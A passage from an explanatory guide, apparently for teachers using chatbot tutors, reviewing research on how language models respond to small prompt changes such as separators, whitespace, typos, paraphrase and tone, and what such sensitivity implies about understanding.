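For each task they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 percentage points. The famous 76-point spread, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task, is the most extreme result among many combinations of task and model. With GPT-3.5, a search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

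Part of a typical spread could be chance, because the best of ten scores will beat the worst even if the formats are equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with every format, and the format only changes which questions it happens to get right. With 1,000 questions, the best of ten formats would still beat the worst by about five points on average. That is close to the most chance would add, since a model usually gets many of the same questions right in every format, so chance can't explain gaps of 50 or 70 points.

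Most of the models in the study were also base models, which continue raw text. The prompts ended with an empty answer field, which in a format like "Answer: " leaves a trailing space, so the boundary problem may have contributed. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, did not remove the spread, and neither did more examples or a larger model.

No format was best for every model, so a teacher can't assume that a layout that worked well with one chatbot will suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points, switching to another format reversed the result by at least two points about 14% of the time.

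Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, reduced the change to one character. A test prompt often contains a few solved questions before the real one, and something has to separate them. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators: a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. Everything else stayed fixed, and the examples and the question went into a single user message inside the normal chat template. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the results were:

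| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | newline, 52.0% | &, 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | !, 80.2% | ), 64.2% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | !, 65.0% | #, 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | !, 60.2% | ?, 30.8% | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | @, 78.6% | ?, 33.0% | 45.6 |

Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the choice of separator. Llama-3.1-70B's scores varied over a slightly smaller range than the 8B version's on MMLU but a larger one on a test of common sense, 40 points compared with 29. Su and colleagues could put any model at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator.

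GPT-4o's spread makes it look more sensitive to the choice of separator than it usually is. It averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8, and the question mark scored more than four standard deviations below that average. The question mark was also the worst choice for Gemma. Straight after a solved example, it might suggest doubt about the answer, so it may change the prompt's meaning as well as its appearance. That explanation doesn't work for "&" or "#", which people commonly use to separate items.

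Su and colleagues studied how separators affect a model by having it find a key in a list and copy the value next to it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers estimated that attention to the right key, meaning the weight the model gives to that part of the prompt, was 25% higher with newlines between the entries than with spaces. Newlines may therefore help a model tell where one item ends and the next begins, and they don't have to be at the end of the prompt to have this effect.

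They tried three remedies:

- **Naming the separator.** They added a line saying that the questions were "separated by" the character in use. Average accuracy rose on all three tests for each of the three models they report. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 27.9 on the common-sense test, but some gains were as small as 1.5. These are averages over the separators, so they show better performance without showing how far the spread shrank.
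- **Choosing a good separator.** The newline and the exclamation mark did well across the three model families. Each small model's best separator beat its own average by between 5 and 12 points.
- **Training on varied separators.** This did not help a small Llama model. Su and colleagues suspect that the training conversations were unsuitable because they contained no lists of examples.

For a teacher whose instructions include sample questions and answers, the easiest precaution is to put each sample on its own line and explain how the samples are separated. But the tests measured correct answers, so it is unknown whether the same precaution makes a tutor more likely to wait for its student.

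### When whitespace carries meaning

A change to whitespace preserves the meaning only if nothing in the task depends on it. In Python, indentation decides which commands belong to a loop. A student might send a tutor this program:

```python
total = 0
for s in [3, 4, 5]:
    total = total + s
    print(total)
```

The program prints 3, 7 and 12. Without the four spaces before `print`, it prints only 12. Both versions are valid, so a tutor that receives the wrong one can correctly explain a program the student didn't write.

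Even trimming only the ends can break the code. If the student pastes only the two indented lines, `strip()` removes the spaces before the first line but not the second, and Python rejects the result because of an unexpected indent. The tutor might then correct a mistake that the software introduced.

Poems pose a similar problem. In "The Red Wheelbarrow", William Carlos Williams splits "wheel" and "barrow" across two lines, and a student may well have to explain why. If the software joins the lines, the chatbot can discuss the break only if its training included the poem, and it won't have included a poem the student wrote. But an extra newline after the poem's last line would normally mean nothing.

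The boundary problem also occurs in code completion. An editor that completes a programmer's unfinished line has to continue from wherever the programmer stopped typing, often in the middle of a name. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor, a company that makes such an editor, described this problem in January 2025 and called for solutions. A chatbot does not have this problem when it receives a whole program in a closed message.

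### What trimming can fix

If two prompts differ only in ordinary whitespace at the ends, trimming makes them identical before they reach the tokenizer, so any remaining difference between the replies is run-to-run variation. Trimming is nearly always safe for a student's typed question. For pasted code or verse, the software should remove blank lines at the ends but keep the first line's indentation.

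Python's `strip()` removes non-breaking spaces, which are common in text copied from web pages, from either end of a text, but it leaves zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen. It also leaves double spaces between words, blank lines between instructions and the separators that Su and colleagues varied. Software that trims only the student's messages will pass on a stray newline in the teacher's instructions every time. Evaluation tools also need to handle whitespace carefully. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes one that moves trailing whitespace from the prompt to the start of each possible answer, so that the space stays attached to the word after it.

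Trimming stray spaces from a prompt may also make a chatbot's replies worse. In *Extra space in system prompt seem to significantly affect output*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a prompt for sorting texts into categories was more than 95% accurate with accidental spaces at the start, but chose the right category only a third of the time after they were trimmed. This is one person's report, and something else may have differed between the two set-ups. But the developer had tested the prompt with the spaces and released it without them, so the test didn't cover the version people would use. A teacher should test a chatbot with the same trimming that its software will apply in normal use.

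## Spelling errors

Software can't trim a misspelt word as it can a stray space at the end of a message, so the model has to infer the intended word from the tokens it receives. It usually infers correctly. In the 2023 tutoring tests, ChatGPT continued the lesson after receiving "i dont knoe".

### How a model recovers the word

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models dictionary definitions and had them name the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They then inserted random characters into the most important words, which could turn "young" into "youneg". The tokenizer has a single token for "young" but splits "youneg" into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to age. A person can still see "young" with an extra letter, but the model receives two tokens that rarely follow each other.

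A chatbot can still recover a misspelled word. The neighbouring pieces of text may be enough, especially if the misspelling was common in the training data. If not, the rest of the sentence can help. For example, few words fit between "a" and "swan" in a definition.

With one typo, the three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, from smallest to largest, named the right word for a definition 86%, 93% and 95% of the time. All three scored 100% without typos because the researchers kept only definitions that each model had answered correctly, so typos could only lower the score.

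Tsuji and colleagues also looked for "neurons", single values computed inside the model, that were unusually active when the text contained a typo. To exclude neurons that reacted only to an unusual split into tokens, they compared the typo "youneg" with a correctly spelt "young" that they had split into "y" and "oung". They found typo-related neurons in the early and late layers, which deal mainly with neighbouring tokens, and in the middle layers, which draw on the wider text.

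Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos cut the smallest model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on correctly spelt ones. This suggests that the model probably recovers misspelt words with much the same machinery that it uses to understand any text, rather than with a separate spell-checker.

### Short messages and rare terms

Spelling correctors traditionally weigh two probabilities:

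$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{typed}, \text{context}) \propto P(\text{typed} \mid \text{word}) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$$

The first factor on the right is the chance that someone who meant this word would type these letters. The second is the chance of the word appearing in this context. A language model doesn't necessarily calculate either, but the formula shows why some misspellings are harder to correct than others. Those in short messages are harder because there is little context, and those of rare terms are harder because the term starts with a low probability.

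The 2024 paper *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* tested GPT-3.5 on common-sense multiple-choice questions with typos in the key word. It used another model to estimate how predictable that word was from the rest of the sentence. GPT-3.5 got fewer questions right when the word was less predictable, and when the typos affected a larger share of the word's letters. For example, three wrong letters can make "dog" unrecognisable but will probably leave "incomprehensible" readable.

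*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) tested whether models could give the standard spelling of informal forms without any context. Most could do so for every form on the list, but "wld" sometimes came back as "wild" instead of "would". Context such as "i wld like to know" makes the intended word obvious.

Student messages in *EduWild* were typically nine words long, but the teacher's instructions and earlier messages also provide context. A tutor with instructions about photosynthesis should have little trouble recognising "fotosinthesis", while a general chatbot that receives a single misspelt line has much less context.

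The evidence on misspelt technical terms is mixed. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites one report that misspelt drug names can lead to prescribing mistakes, and another that GPT-4 answered medical questions just as well after three characters were changed. Both could be true, since the rest of a message may not make clear which drug a misspelt name refers to.

### Slips, sounds and shortcuts

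People misspell words for different reasons, and the results look different. Here are invented versions of a student's answer, "because the plant needs light":

| Kind of error | What the student might type |
|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | becuase the plant needs ligth |
| A child's spelling by sound | becos theplant neds lite |
| Second-language writing | becouse the plant need the light |
| Texting style | bc plant needs light |

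Most studies simulate only keyboard slips, some more realistically than others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. It makes more errors in long words and towards the ends of words. On average, readers judged 10 of its 15 English sentences natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program did not take the keyboard layout into account.

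How realistic the typos are makes a big difference to the results. Zhao and colleagues gave a small Gemma model school mathematics problems with four typos for every ten words. The model scored 42.7% with keyboard-based typos and 26.0% with cruder ones. It scored 36.2% with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, though that collection also includes some word substitutions. Studies that insert random letters, as Tsuji and colleagues did, may therefore exaggerate the harm done by ordinary typos.

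Children's spelling, which often runs words together, splits them or follows their sound, is harder to simulate. *Who's the Best Detective?* (2023) used 677 real answers that fourth-graders had typed to their teachers' mathematics questions. GPT-3 had to pick out the incoherent answers, such as random letters or swearing, but fewer than half of the answers it flagged were incoherent. Misspellings made its flags less reliable for several types of question, but more reliable for the most common type. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on some examples, it dismissed a correct answer as nonsense because the child had joined two words. Those models are long out of date, but the newer typo benchmarks still leave out children's writing.

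Most research on second-language English has used language models to imitate learners. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at set levels of proficiency. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and "mechanics" (spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting). Texting style gets less attention. The Twitter study tested whether models recognise informal spellings, but not whether those spellings make their answers worse.

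Real messages can also combine several kinds of error. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested learner-style English and typos separately and together in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*. They warn against claiming that a model is reliable beyond the conditions tested.

### Why a typo can disturb a model more than a synonym

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far small changes move a model's internal state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at each layer. If $h$ is that state and $p$ is the probability of the expected next token, then for small shifts

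$$|\Delta \log p| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The last term is the size of the shift, and the term before it is how steeply the log probability responds to shifts. If the steepness is 0.02 and the shift is 10, the log probability can change by at most 0.2, so a probability of 50% could rise to about 61% or fall to about 41%. A larger shift allows a larger change in the reply but doesn't guarantee one.

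Liu and Chu took 500 open-ended requests and made one to three changes to each. The changes were typos, formatting faults such as doubled spaces and stray capitals, or synonyms chosen by a language model. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos changed the internal state most and synonyms least. A human reader would probably rank them in the opposite order, because a synonym, unlike a typo, can change the shade of meaning. Liu and Chu suggest that typos break up tokens the most, while a reworded prompt keeps most of its tokens.

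They also suggest why models are sensitive to such changes. An image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same class closer together through much of its network, but in the language models, prompts with the same meaning drifted further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the difference between the prompts' internal states to zero at one layer reduced the sensitivity. This supports the explanation, although making two internal states identical would be expected to do that anyway.

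The formula is less reliable in the later layers because it depends on the shift being small, and in one Llama model the shift grew from almost nothing to about 70. The largest of the eleven models had only 4 billion parameters, so the ranking of typos, formatting faults and synonyms may not hold for the much larger models behind current chatbots.

### Effects on answers

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, reports that large language models generally do worse on misspelt text. How much worse depends on the language and the task. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages, putting typos in the questions but not in the instructions. These are average scores for the instruction-tuned models with clean questions and with one typo for every ten words, which is about one per student message in *EduWild*:

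| Model family | English | Russian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.4 → 57.5 | 57.3 → 50.5 | 47.3 → 42.3 |
| Qwen | 62.3 → 58.8 | 55.0 → 52.4 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| OLMo | 57.5 → 55.8 | 41.9 → 35.3 | 20.3 → 19.1 |

The English losses were small, and Gemma's score rose, presumably by chance. Typos hardly affected the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they considerably lowered scores in mathematics, where the model has to reason through several steps. With four typos for every ten words, Gemma's average mathematics score fell from about 48 to 33. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost proportionally less than small ones, but the largest Qwen model lost the same share as the smallest. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that an automated marking system's scores barely changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong.

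Spelling errors can also affect how well a model follows instructions. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) put errors into the prompts of six models that were translating text. Spelling errors did more harm than awkward phrasing, which sometimes helped. Often the translation was no worse, but the model followed its instructions less well. A teacher writing instructions for a chatbot tutor should therefore take the short time needed to check the spelling, because a misspelt "wait for my answer" might leave the facts intact and still spoil the lesson.

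Zhou and colleagues also found that prompts with better mechanics (spelling, punctuation and formatting) went with slightly better replies, although the 34 open models they tested rarely copied misspellings. Mechanics was scored on a four-point scale and reply quality on a five-point scale. Across the aspects of fluency linked to reply quality, each step up went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points, and mechanics was among the aspects with larger gains. A tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points. A language model scored the replies, and its scores matched human ratings only moderately (a correlation of 0.55). The study also can't separate the effect of spelling from that of punctuation and formatting.

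### The patient-message study

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied medical advice instead of test scores in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They took 61 cancer cases with patients' questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways that should not affect the advice. They then gave the originals and the altered versions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model. Each model answered three times at a temperature of 0.7. Another run of Llama-3-8B labelled whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a further resource, such as a test.

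They also measured how often the advice changed when the message stayed the same, and subtracted this from their results. The figures below are therefore changes beyond ordinary run-to-run variation, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice about managing at home, in either direction | Extra changes towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
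| Extra spaces and newlines | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| "Colourful" language | 12.9 | 6.5 |

Gourabathina and colleagues summarise the first column as an average increase of about 7 to 9% across the nine changes. This figure counts changes in advice in both directions, so it doesn't mean that 7 to 9% more patients were told to stay at home. The average for changes towards managing at home was about 4.6 points. For typos it was 1.0, plus or minus 2.6, which suggests that most of the extra changes in advice were towards more care. The study shows that typos made the advice less stable, but not that they made models send more patients home.

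The typos weren't very realistic either. The program inserted or replaced letters at random in 3% of positions, producing phrases such as "the pastV feWw days". Given what Zhao and colleagues found about random letters, ordinary typos might have less effect. Unlike padding at the end of a prompt, the extra spaces could fall inside a word and break up its tokens, as a misspelling does.

Informal language had the largest effect. Llama-3-8B wrote the "colourful" versions, adding exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really". These additions may change the meaning, since a doctor might reasonably hear alarm in a patient's tone.

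In a second experiment, the models diagnosed about 1,300 cases, some through simulated conversations. Typos lowered accuracy by roughly 7%, as did nearly every other change, including capital letters and swapping the patient's gender where it was irrelevant. Because such different changes caused similar losses, it is hard to attribute the effect of typos to spelling in particular.

### When the mistake is another word

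Some typing mistakes, such as "meiosis" for "mitosis", produce another valid word, so nothing in the tokens looks wrong. Typo benchmarks tend to avoid these cases. Zhao and colleagues left digits and number words unchanged so that altered quantities would not distort the results. This makes the test cleaner but excludes mistakes that students make, such as typing 15 for 16. In Chinese and Japanese, typists enter the sound and pick the characters from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong word. Zhao and colleagues left out Chinese because it needs a different simulation, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) has begun to test such errors in Japanese.

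"Miosis" is especially hard to interpret because it is one letter short of both "meiosis" and "mitosis", and is also the medical term for a narrowing of the pupil. Suppose the lesson rules out the eye and makes mitosis nine times as likely as meiosis. If students are equally likely to misspell either word this way, the formula above gives mitosis a probability of 90%. A tutor that always assumed mitosis would explain the wrong process to one in ten of the students who typed "miosis". It could avoid this by asking, in one short message, which process the student meant.

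A wrong term may also reflect a misconception. A student who writes that skin cells divide by meiosis may believe it, and a tutor that treats "meiosis" as a typo for "mitosis" would miss the misunderstanding.

### Correcting the spelling first

One remedy is to have a model correct the message before a separate request answers it. If this works, the misspelt and correct versions become the same prompt, much as trimming makes prompts with and without stray spaces the same. The 2024 GPT-3.5 experiment tested this on 2,458 damaged questions that the model had answered correctly when they were intact. GPT-3.5 got 88.8% right when it answered the damaged questions directly and 92.0% when it corrected the spelling first, which removed 28% of the errors.

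The gain came mostly from easy cases. When the damage was severe or the word was hard to predict, correction sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, probably because a model can ignore a garbled word, but replacing it with a plausible wrong word changes the meaning of the question. Every question in the final test contained a typo, so the 92.0% doesn't measure any harm to messages without typos. Such harm is a real possibility, since the experimenter noticed GPT-3.5 "correcting" questions that had no typos and had to reword the prompt to discourage it.

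A more cautious corrector would make fewer such mistakes. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) prompted the model to change as little as possible and to keep any response already spelt correctly. Such a prompt would protect most technical terms and names, but it would also leave "meiosis" unchanged when the student meant "mitosis".

For a biology tutor, it is probably safest to keep the student's original message in the prompt and add the suggested correction beside it, so that the original wording is still available if the correction is wrong. Current models may understand ordinary spelling errors just as well without the correction, so the extra step may not be worthwhile.

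Silent correction defeats the purpose of a language lesson. If a student writes "becouse the plant need the light" and the software corrects it, the tutor may praise a sentence the student didn't write, and the student will go on making both mistakes. *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025) describes SPIRE, a spell-checker that uses the learner's own error to build a short interactive lesson modelled on the work of speech-language pathologists. A tutor can do something similar only if it receives the misspelling, so a language teacher should check that the platform passes on exactly what the student typed.

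## Rewording, reordering and changes that carry meaning

A misspelling can tell a language tutor what its student needs to practise, while a biology tutor can usually ignore it. Whether a chatbot should respond to a small change therefore depends on what the change tells it about the task or the student. Here are five pairs of prompts for the biology tutor:

| Change | First version | Second version | What should differ in the reply |
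|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ask one short question and wait for my answer. | Ask a single brief question, then stop until I reply. | Only the wording |
| Harmless reordering | Use British spelling. Keep replies under 100 words. | Keep replies under 100 words. Use British spelling. | Only the wording |
| Reordering that matters | Explain photosynthesis, then ask me a question. | Ask me a question, then explain photosynthesis. | The order of the lesson |
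| Politeness | Why are leaves green? | Could you please tell me why leaves are green? | At most the tone |
| Reading level | Why are leaves green? I'm nine. | Why are leaves green? I'm revising for my biology degree. | Vocabulary and depth, but not the facts |

Whether the tutor waits shouldn't depend on which paraphrase it receives, but it should adapt to the student's level, talking about pigments to the degree student and "the green stuff in leaves" to the child. The level may be harder to judge when a student doesn't state it, because an adult learning English may write as simply as a nine-year-old.

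A chatbot tutor can also fail by giving the same response when a change in the prompt should alter it. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines competent performance as depending on the properties that matter to the task and being invariant to the others, which rules out both faults. A chatbot that sent every student the same paragraph would pass a test that measured only invariance.

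### Paraphrases and tone

It is hard to write a paraphrase that changes nothing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt for labelling business texts. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns, as in "make an assessment of" for "assess", changed them by 16.5 points. The version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8.4 to 28.1 points. These results come from one prompt, so the ranking of these changes may not hold elsewhere.

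*Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models about the ordinary meaning of words, which courts consider when they interpret laws, and put each question in nine versions. In 2,061 of 2,070 combinations of model and question, the model gave both possible judgments at least once. This result is less damning than it sounds, because one differing answer in nine is enough to count and some versions added a negation, which is easy to misread.

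Some of this sensitivity may come from the texts being labelled. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models generally changed their labels more often on texts that human coders disagreed about, though the pattern varied between models. If a text is borderline, a slight change of emphasis in the instructions may be a fair reason to label it differently.

Order has less evidence of its own, and the reordered lesson prompts of 2023 don't help because both orders failed.

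In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put prefixes in seven tones, from flattery to death threats, before 570 multiple-choice questions and ran each version ten times. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst tone was 1.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for GPT-4o, 11.1 for GPT-5-nano and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The large gaps came from extreme tones. Flash Lite scored 60.5% after flattery and 70.9% with no prefix, while ordinary politeness changed no model's score by more than about two points. Their earlier study, with only 50 questions, had found that GPT-4o scored four points higher with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. When they repeated that test in 2026, the difference was 0.4 points.

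Results for longer answers are less reassuring. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Kumar (2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in three languages and found that politeness improved average response quality by up to 11%, depending on the language and the model. Tone can also change a response with little effect on its accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o got 88.7% of questions right with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones, but the average token count was 1,366 for polite prompts and 1,199 for rude ones, a gap too large to be explained by a few polite words.

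### Ignoring a change that matters

A student who asks what gas plants give off in the dark needs a different answer from one who asks about plants in sunlight. A tutor that answers "oxygen" to both has probably mistaken the first question for the more familiar second one.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which models are given altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have kept giving this answer when the mother is the one who died, or when the wording stresses that the surgeon is a man.

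Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same fault in programming. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and had a language model swap important words, such as "max" for "min". Six models, including the one that had made the swaps, then wrote programs for the altered problems. The researchers ran the programs against the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had solved the old problem. When the starter code kept its original function name, 46% of the programs passed, compared with 34% when the name was neutral.

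Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the models adapted in the other 54% of cases, but that figure is probably too high. A program can fail the old tests because it solves neither problem, and the models failed 8–15% of the problems even before any change. But some of the 46% may be excusable. If a function has "max" in its name and "min" in its description, the model has to guess which one is the mistake.

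The researchers also deleted words in steps. When they kept the function name, about 85% of programs still passed after the last step. They describe this as losing 90% of the prompt, but their method section describes removing a tenth of the remaining words ten times, which would remove about 65%. Either way, the models were inferring the rest of a familiar problem from its name. This is useful if the guess is right, but a tutor that receives half a question should often ask what the student meant.

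### Likely and unlikely wordings

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offered an influential explanation for such behaviour. They argued that models are still shaped by their training to predict the next word of internet text, even when they do something else. Models should therefore do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the question and the correct answer are likely sequences of words.

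The argument about answers uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The last factor is how common the output is as text. This shouldn't matter in a task with only one right answer, but if a model's mapping from input to output is slightly uncertain, several outputs remain possible, and the model will tend to produce the most common one.

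McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including simple ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

The probability of the input mattered much less. It had a large effect on recalling birthdays, where GPT-4 scored 99% for people mentioned often online and 23% for obscure ones, but little or no effect on most other tasks. The paper is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests that a model handles a common wording better than a rare one with the same content.

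Two smaller experiments tested wording directly:

- **A familiar formula.** Both models were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt said that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. They also improved, though, when the prompt opened with "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which adds no information.
- **Numbers in different forms.** GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were in digits, 39% in lower-case words, 35% in capitals and 17% in alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). Only the alternating capitals were clearly worse than the rest. They are rare, but they also break words into unusual tokens, as typos do, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

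McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. The models they tested are long out of date, but a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), found the same pattern in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did better when the correct answer was likely text and used more tokens when it wasn't.

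For a chatbot tutor, how likely the required output is may matter more than unusual wording in the instructions. To follow "Wait for my answer", the model has to stop where an answer would be the more likely text. This explanation fits the invented answers of 2023, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Factual questions and opinions

Some questions have no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (July 2026), Kamal, Patwary and colleagues compared three sets of factual multiple-choice questions with three sets of survey questions about politics and values. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero but did not give the versions.

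Their measure is the share of a question's versions that receive its most common answer. If eight versions out of ten get the answer B, the consistency is 0.8. The averages were:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
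| Different labels for the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| **All changes** | **0.849** | **0.787** |

Belief-style questions were less stable with every kind of change, though the gap for synonyms is negligible. The figures for reordered options are so low that they need checking. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted new labels back to the original letters, but for reordered options they mention only that they tracked the correct answer, which survey questions don't have. If they compared letters without allowing for the new order, a model that chose the same option every time would look inconsistent. Without the figures for reordered options, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863, and the gap shrinks from 6.2 to 4.6 points.

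The pattern also varies by model. For Qwen, the kind of change had its strongest statistical effect on a set of factual science questions.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that a model's answer to a value question shouldn't count as its belief unless the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. In a lesson, though, a consistent answer may still be wrong. If a student asks whether zoos should exist, a teacher may want a chatbot tutor to set out both sides, and a tutor that says "no" to every wording of the question wouldn't do that.

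### Wording that goes with stable results

A month later, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features that make a prompt less sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variations of each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

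The original instruction had ten variations, two of each of five kinds: a thorough paraphrase, irrelevant background, a different style, vaguer wording, and typos with messy spacing. The vaguer versions don't preserve the meaning, but Grok scored all eleven answers against the original instruction, so Qwen could lose marks for responding properly to a vaguer version.

Instructions with higher average scores had more consistent scores. Across the 12,000 instructions, the average was about 1.08 points lower for each extra point of standard deviation, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a "scaling law", but it may be mostly arithmetic. Suppose all eleven answers score 90, and then one drops to 35. The average falls from 90 to 85 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 16. On a scale with a ceiling, occasional bad answers will always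 produce this pattern.

The finding about wording is more useful. Xie and colleagues compared the 3,247 instructions that had both high and stable scores with the other 8,753, and two features stood out:

- **Specialist terms**, such as "algorithm", "protocol" and "specification".
- **Explicit directions**, such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation".

Instructions that contain "algorithm" are often about coding, so the subject could explain the difference. To test the features themselves, Xie and colleagues had a program add them to 2,000 prompts for each of six kinds of task. Grok's scores changed as follows:

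| Task | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

Scores became more stable on every task, but average quality fell in health and creative writing. The new prompts also included requirements that the old ones lacked. In one example, the original prompt was for a Python function that sorts a list, and the improved version specified a particular method, QuickSort, which naturally leaves less room for the answers to vary.

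A teacher can still make instructions more specific. "Ask one question, then end your message" leaves less to interpret than "be interactive". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a similar result: explicit rules for classifying a text did more than any other part of the prompt it tested to bring models into line with human coders, though the gain was only about 0.03. But an instruction that the teacher doesn't want, such as a fixed list of steps for discussing a poem, would make the chatbot's behaviour more stable and the lesson worse.

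### Does brittleness show a lack of understanding?

Many people draw a larger conclusion from all this, which is that a model that loses its way when someone rewords an instruction never understood the instruction. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the general form of this reasoning, which they call the robustness strategy. Applied to instructions, it runs:

1. A model that understands an instruction should follow it in any wording with the same meaning.
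2. The model follows the instruction in one wording but not in another with the same meaning.
3. Understanding is therefore no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that it understands.

The first premise matches how teachers judge students. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor will suspect memorised answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes a similar point about someone who navigates a city by a rule about turning right. The rule works until a road is blocked, whereas someone who knew the city could find another route.

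How strongly a failure on a paraphrase counts against understanding depends on how much more often a model would fail if it didn't understand the instruction. Suppose a model that understands the instruction would fail a given paraphrase 20% of the time, and one that doesn't would fail it 60% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely should put the chance of understanding at 25% after one failure. If both would fail equally often, the failure is not evidence either way. The main objections are reasons to think the two rates are closer than they look.

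One is that a capable system can fail for unrelated reasons. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam through nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three equivalents in language models:

- **Extra demands.** A model may do worse when someone asks which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", than when researchers simply compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. The question requires an ability to discuss grammar as well as a grasp of it.
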